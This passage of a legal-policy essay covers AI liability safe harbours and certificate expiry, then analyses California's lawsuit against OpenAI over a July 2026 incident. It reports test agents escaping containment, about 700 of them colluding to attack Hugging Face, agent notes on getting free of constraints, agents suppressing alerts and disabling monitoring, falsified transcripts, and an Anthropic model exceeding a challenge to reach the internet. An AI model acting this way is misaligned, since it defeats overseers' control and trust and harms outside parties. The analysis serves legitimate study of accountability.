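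SB 53 gives California no comparable power. It penalizes developers that break their own frameworks but provides no remedy when a developer follows a framework that has become inadequate. The EU's AI Act distinguishes more clearly between existing and new models. As adopted in 2024, it gave developers of general-purpose models already on the market by August 2025 two more years to comply.

AI regulators would not need to copy the nuclear rule closely. It protects owners from having to rebuild concrete and steel structures whenever an official's position changes, whereas an AI developer can often add a filter in days. The rule's cost-benefit test would also depend on estimates of rare events, so it would be as uncertain as the Hand formula.

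The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) promised, in the enforcement guide it used until 2025, not to apply later, higher standards when deciding whether a firm had breached the FCA's general principles. It added that a firm could still face consequences for poor conduct even if that conduct was widespread in the industry, which is close to Judge Hand's view in *The T. J. Hooper*. Under a related policy, the FCA does not act against conduct that it considers to have been in line with its guidance at the time.

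In 2023 the FCA introduced a stricter duty to look after retail customers. Firms had to review products they had already sold and treat the customers who held them better from then on, but the FCA would judge the firms' earlier conduct by the rules in force at the time.

A policy like this offers less certainty when the earlier standard was vague. In 2010 the FCA's predecessor told banks how to reassess complaints about payment protection insurance, which they had sold to many borrowers who did not need it or could not claim on it. The banks argued in court that the regulator was using general principles to condemn sales that had followed its detailed rules. The High Court ruled against them in 2011, holding that the principles had applied all along and could require more than the detailed rules did. The regulator had therefore applied the standards of the time, though the banks could still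 feel that nobody had told them what those standards were. Firms eventually paid more than £38 billion in compensation.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour offers more certainty, because it protects a firm from some liability if it met a standard set in advance. Ohio created one for data security in 2018. A business sued in tort over a breach of personal data blamed on inadequate security has a defence if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework.

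The business must prove that it qualifies for the defence, which does not cover claims for breach of contract. The law does not require anyone to adopt a framework, but a business that follows none is judged under ordinary negligence law without the defence.

Ohio's law also deals with changing standards by giving a business one year to conform after a revised framework is published. A court judging an old breach can therefore work out from published dates which version applied. But it must still decide whether the programme "reasonably" conformed, and knowing about the breach could influence that judgment.

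California considered a similar exchange for AI. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, proposing that the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems and that certified developers receive some protection in injury lawsuits. The bill did not become law that year. Any bill not passed by the end of the two-year legislative session on 30 November 2026 lapsed.

Fathom, one of the main groups promoting private certification, argues that AI changes so much before a court rules on negligence that companies learn little from the verdict about what reasonable care now requires. It also worries about leaving these questions to judges and juries who are not experts. It wants experts to update the standards constantly and give companies clear ways to meet them, though it accepts that injured people need a chance to bring their claims to court.

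Dean Ball, a fellow at Fathom, outlines two ways to protect AI developers from some liability in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. In the first, developers accept a central regulator in return for limits on their liability. The regulator could be a government agency or a private body like the one that oversees American securities brokers. In the second, the companies or a standards body write down best practices, and developers that follow them are protected. The second resembles Ohio's law, because a start-up that thinks it has a better method can use it and rely on insurance instead. Ball concedes that centralised regulators have political problems and that courts have gradually eroded limits on liability in the past.

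A safe harbour would reduce hindsight bias because jurors in 2031 would decide whether the developer held a valid certificate in March 2026, instead of estimating how probable the accident had seemed. The accident does not make it any more or less likely that the certificate existed. A developer would also know before release what it had to do, which it cannot know under the Hand formula.

Victims bear the most obvious loss when a certificate defeats negligence claims. Suppose a certified standard requires a developer to monitor only its riskiest users, and the developer does no more than that. A careful company would have estimated the yearly risk at 6%. At that risk, monitoring everyone else would have cost $1.4 million a year and prevented $1.5 million of expected harm, so the developer was negligent under the Hand formula. The net economic loss from its decision is only $100,000 a year,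 but the certificate would leave victims to bear an average of $1.5 million a year.

Legislators could offer less generous protection. Connecticut's 2021 data-security law protects a qualifying business only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. This is like applying the business judgment rule only to punitive damages, and it seems the best compromise for AI while nobody knows how good the standards will be. Another option is to make certified developers pay into a fund or buy insurance that compensates victims without proof of fault.

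Capture by the industry is harder to prevent. Frontier developers employ many of the people who know how to test the most capable models, so any body that writes the standard will depend on their help, and those companies will benefit from a lenient standard. If developers can also choose between competing certifiers and pay the one they choose, a strict certifier will lose business. A complete safe harbour would also stop courts from finding that a whole industry has been too slow.

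### Expiry dates and recertification

Even a standard written in good faith goes out of date. NIST published version 1.1 of its cybersecurity framework in April 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024. Ohio's one-year period for adopting the revision began only when version 2.0 was published, so a business could rely on version 1.1 for almost seven years. Anthropic, by contrast, published at least nine versions of its safety framework in less than three years.

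An expiry date would force certifiers to look again. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a new test or a new danger makes a standard out of date, and that a certificate costs a developer $300,000. These figures are invented, but they show the trade-off:

| Certificate lasts | Chance the standard is out of date by expiry | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14% | $1.2 million |
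| 1 year | 46% | $300,000 |
| 3 years | 84% | $100,000 |

Short certificates protect victims better, but they give developers less certainty and would be a heavy burden for small companies. A fixed period also can't account for a dangerous discovery that may come the day after a certificate is issued. A better rule might limit certificates to one year and require early review after a serious incident, a substantial modification to the model or the publication of an important new test. The developer would then have perhaps 30 days to adapt, instead of Ohio's year, and would lose its protection for later conduct if it did not.

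Recertification helps only if the certifier updates the standard as well as rechecking the developer against it. Legislators could make the standard expire, so that a certifier that failed to update it would have no valid standard to apply. Delay would then also hurt the industry, which would otherwise benefit from keeping an old, lenient standard.

Lawmakers must also decide which date the certificate has to cover. If it needs to be valid only when a model is released, a developer could keep a hosted model running for years under a standard everyone else had abandoned. If it must be valid when the injury occurs, a developer that published a model's weights could lose protection because of a change it cannot apply to copies on other people's computers. It would be fairer to require that the certificate was valid when the developer made each decision the victim challenges. A certificate that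 later expired would then still protect the release in March 2026, but not a decision in 2027 to leave the model running unchanged.

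## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July 2026 incident

No safe harbour or detailed official standard covered the tests OpenAI was running in July 2026. The court hearing California's lawsuit over them will have to work out what the company knew and promised at the time, using evidence that mostly became public later.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), had intentionally reduced their safeguards for the test. AI agents running on those models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face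 disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison.

### What California has to prove

California's Attorney General filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. The complaint does not claim ordinary negligence. Florida's June suit claimed both ordinary negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

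Under the Unfair Competition Law, California needs to prove only one of the first three claims below.

| Claim | What California must prove | Why the date matters |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful practice | OpenAI broke some other law | The other law must have applied at the time |
| Unfair practice | Under one common test, the harm outweighed the practice's usefulness. Under another, the practice offended a policy behind a specific law. | Weighing harm fairly requires an estimate of the risk before the attack |
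| Fraudulent practice | OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public | The court compares each statement with OpenAI's practice when it made the statement |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI helped create a condition that substantially and unreasonably interfered with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people | The court may have to decide what OpenAI knew when it created the condition |

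California could therefore win by showing only that OpenAI's statements were misleading, even if the company's testing was reasonable by the standards of July 2026. The state would not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

A company could in principle violate SB 53 by breaking a promise in its safety framework. But a promise that appeared only in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework may no longer have been binding by July. Even if it wasn't binding, the promise could have misled the public.

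Public nuisance fits less naturally, because the claim usually concerns something like pollution or a blocked road, and these agents attacked one company. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anything connected to the internet and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself. OpenAI could answer that a risk of future attacks does not yet interfere with a considerable number of people.

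In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that manufacturers had actually known of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use inside homes decades earlier. A court might not extend this rule to a company's own experiments, but if it did, California would have to prove that OpenAI actually knew of the hazard, not just that it should have known.

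The possible penalty also depends on the claim. If a court counted each of 80 escapes from control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, at $2,500 per violation. Misleading statements could cost far more, because courts can count each communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh.

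### The allegations and OpenAI's reply

Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company broke its own policies and, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) identifies one of those policies as the continuous monitoring described in the Preparedness Framework.

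Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents over 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. California has not yet proved any of these allegations in court.

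OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent report, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes OpenAI's objection that the suit singles the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab".

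That last point could help or hurt OpenAI, depending on when the labs identified the challenge. If they knew before July that agents under test might escape and attack outsiders, the attack was easier to foresee. If they learned this afterwards by investigating their own systems, OpenAI has a better argument that careful developers did not foresee the danger either. Most of the rest of the reply is about what OpenAI has done since the attack, which matters more for deciding what a court should order than for judging the July test.

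On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). California courts generally would not accept the new monitoring as proof of earlier fault, but OpenAI could cite it to argue that a court order is unnecessary. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California ordinarily have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer may not be due until mid-December or later.

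### What existed before July and what came later

| Evidence | When it dates from | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's warnings about AI cyberattacks | Nearly a decade before the suit onwards, according to Bonta | OpenAI knew of the broad danger |
| OpenAI's statement that its internal monitoring did not work in real time | February 2026 | OpenAI knew of a weakness in its monitoring of an earlier model |
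| An agent's notes on getting free of OpenAI's constraints, and tests in which monitoring had been disconnected | Before the attack, according to press reports | A specific warning, if someone with authority had seen it |
| Over 80 losses of control | Individual dates not public | A pattern, if OpenAI had noticed it by July |
| OpenAI's finding that guardrails it uses in its public products would have detected the attack | After the attack | A precaution may already have been available |
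| OpenAI's report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | October 2026 | The danger may be continuing |

The 80 cases are hard to interpret without dates. They would be strong evidence if OpenAI had known about 60 of them by the end of June, but much weaker if staff found nearly all of them while searching old logs in August. The number of tests also matters. A company running 100 tests a week should have expected almost one case a week if the 80 came from 10,000 tests, but only about one every 125 weeks if they came from a million. A court would also need to know how many of the cases affected anyone outside OpenAI.

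OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a finding about its guardrails that could be more damaging than evidence of a safeguard invented after the attack, because OpenAI may already have had these guardrails running elsewhere. But confirming that a tool recognises a known attack is easier than noticing an unexpected one. The models' task was to hack, so a monitor that reacted to all hacking would have raised alarms constantly. A court should ask whether the guardrails could have distinguished an attack on an outsider from the test itself, and how many false alarms staff would have had to check.

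The October report came too late to show what OpenAI knew in July. Boone reports that Bonta cites it in the complaint, along with November research in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both are relevant to whether OpenAI's current tests are dangerous and what safeguards a judge should require. The judge would have to consider them on those questions without letting them influence the decision about July.

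Outsiders still cannot tell when OpenAI first had reason to suspect an escape. In its first public account, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the unusual activity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Bonta says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both accounts could be true if the team noticed something odd without realising that agents had escaped.

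The independent investigation does not resolve whether the incident was foreseeable, because evidence about that would mostly come from before 7 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary. Their report mentions earlier incidents from training but concentrates on that week, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

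### Why the state had no incident report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. KQED interprets the law as exempting the July attack because it caused no injury or catastrophic harm and happened during a type of evaluation the law excludes.

One category of reportable incident requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The category excludes incidents in evaluations designed to produce such behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, so someone could argue that the exclusion did not apply. California would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

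The gap makes the case harder to judge. If developers had to report every serious escape during testing, the state would have dated accounts of many of the 80 cases and could see which ones OpenAI knew about before July. Instead, Bonta has to rely on what OpenAI tells him or what a court orders it to produce. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced on 23 July, would leave a similar gap because it also excludes structured testing from its reporting rules.

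The lack of a reporting duty does not make the test lawful. In California courts, the legislature's permission for conduct blocks a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, but the mere absence of a prohibition does not.

### Records that could settle foreseeability

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general, not including California's, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, demanding that the company preserve 11 categories of material. The categories include earlier intrusions by OpenAI's agents, the notes an agent left and OpenAI's response to them, procedures for keeping evaluations safe, and any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards. The attorneys general warned of sanctions for lost evidence. They also asked OpenAI to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could run one safely.

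After receiving the letter, OpenAI could hardly deny that it had a duty to preserve evidence, although the letter is not a court order and does not entitle the states to see anything. The letter also came too late to protect anything OpenAI had already deleted. This could matter because, according to press reports the attorneys general quote, the tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

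The most useful document would be a dated approval for the July test, if OpenAI wrote one. It could show who agreed to reduce the safeguards, what they had been told about the test environment, and whether anyone had proposed closer monitoring and at what cost. A list of the 80 cases with the date an employee first noticed each one would be almost as useful. Together they could show whether someone at OpenAI saw signs of an escape and the company ignored them, or whether it missed them, which might only show that its monitoring was poor.

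A third possible source is an agreement OpenAI signed when Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee's minutes might show whether it had considered the unreleased model before the test, though the duty may not have applied to experimental models.

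The agents' transcripts also need checking, because noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of those the investigators examined were falsified.

METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Investigators might explain why the agents attacked without showing that anyone should have expected it, since a cause found in the autumn may have been invisible in June.

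### What other developers were doing

In April, according to KQED, an early Mythos model at Anthropic also escaped from an isolated system and sent a message, as a researcher had challenged it to do. It then went beyond the challenge by reaching the wider internet. If OpenAI's staff knew about this, they had reason to take it seriously, although Anthropic's researcher had asked for an escape and OpenAI's had not.

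At the time of KQED's July report, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures. The other developers may have had better containment, or they may not have looked for failures or disclosed the ones they found. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. These reports came after July, and the groups' allegations are also unproven.

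A count of incidents does not show what precautions the other companies took. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If that was normal in July, OpenAI can argue that it followed common practice, but a court may still find the whole industry too lax. The closest comparison would be with how other companies tested hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Most of that evidence is probably in their private files, and the nonprofits' suit could uncover some of it.

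### Where hindsight could enter

A judge will probably decide much of this case without a jury, but in experiments, knowing the outcome influenced professional judges too. Hindsight bias could easily affect how the judge reads the agent's notes, so the judge would need to see how many equally strange results OpenAI's staff had found before July and how many had led to nothing.

Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED after the attack that one focus of the job had been what would happen when models became able to cheat their way through a company's infrastructure. A memo from that time would be better evidence than this recollection, especially if OpenAI's managers had read it.

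The judge must also decide how precisely OpenAI needed to foresee the attack. An agent leaving its test environment was much easier to predict than hundreds of agents cooperating to attack another company. Bonta's case is stronger if OpenAI only needed to foresee the general danger, rather than the attack's scale and coordination.

OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", which could mislead a court in the opposite direction, because people may have expected an event even if it was the first of its kind. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. But Hugging Face did not yet know that the agents had come from a safety test. A forecast that criminals would use AI agents to attack companies is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have expected its own test to lead to such an attack.
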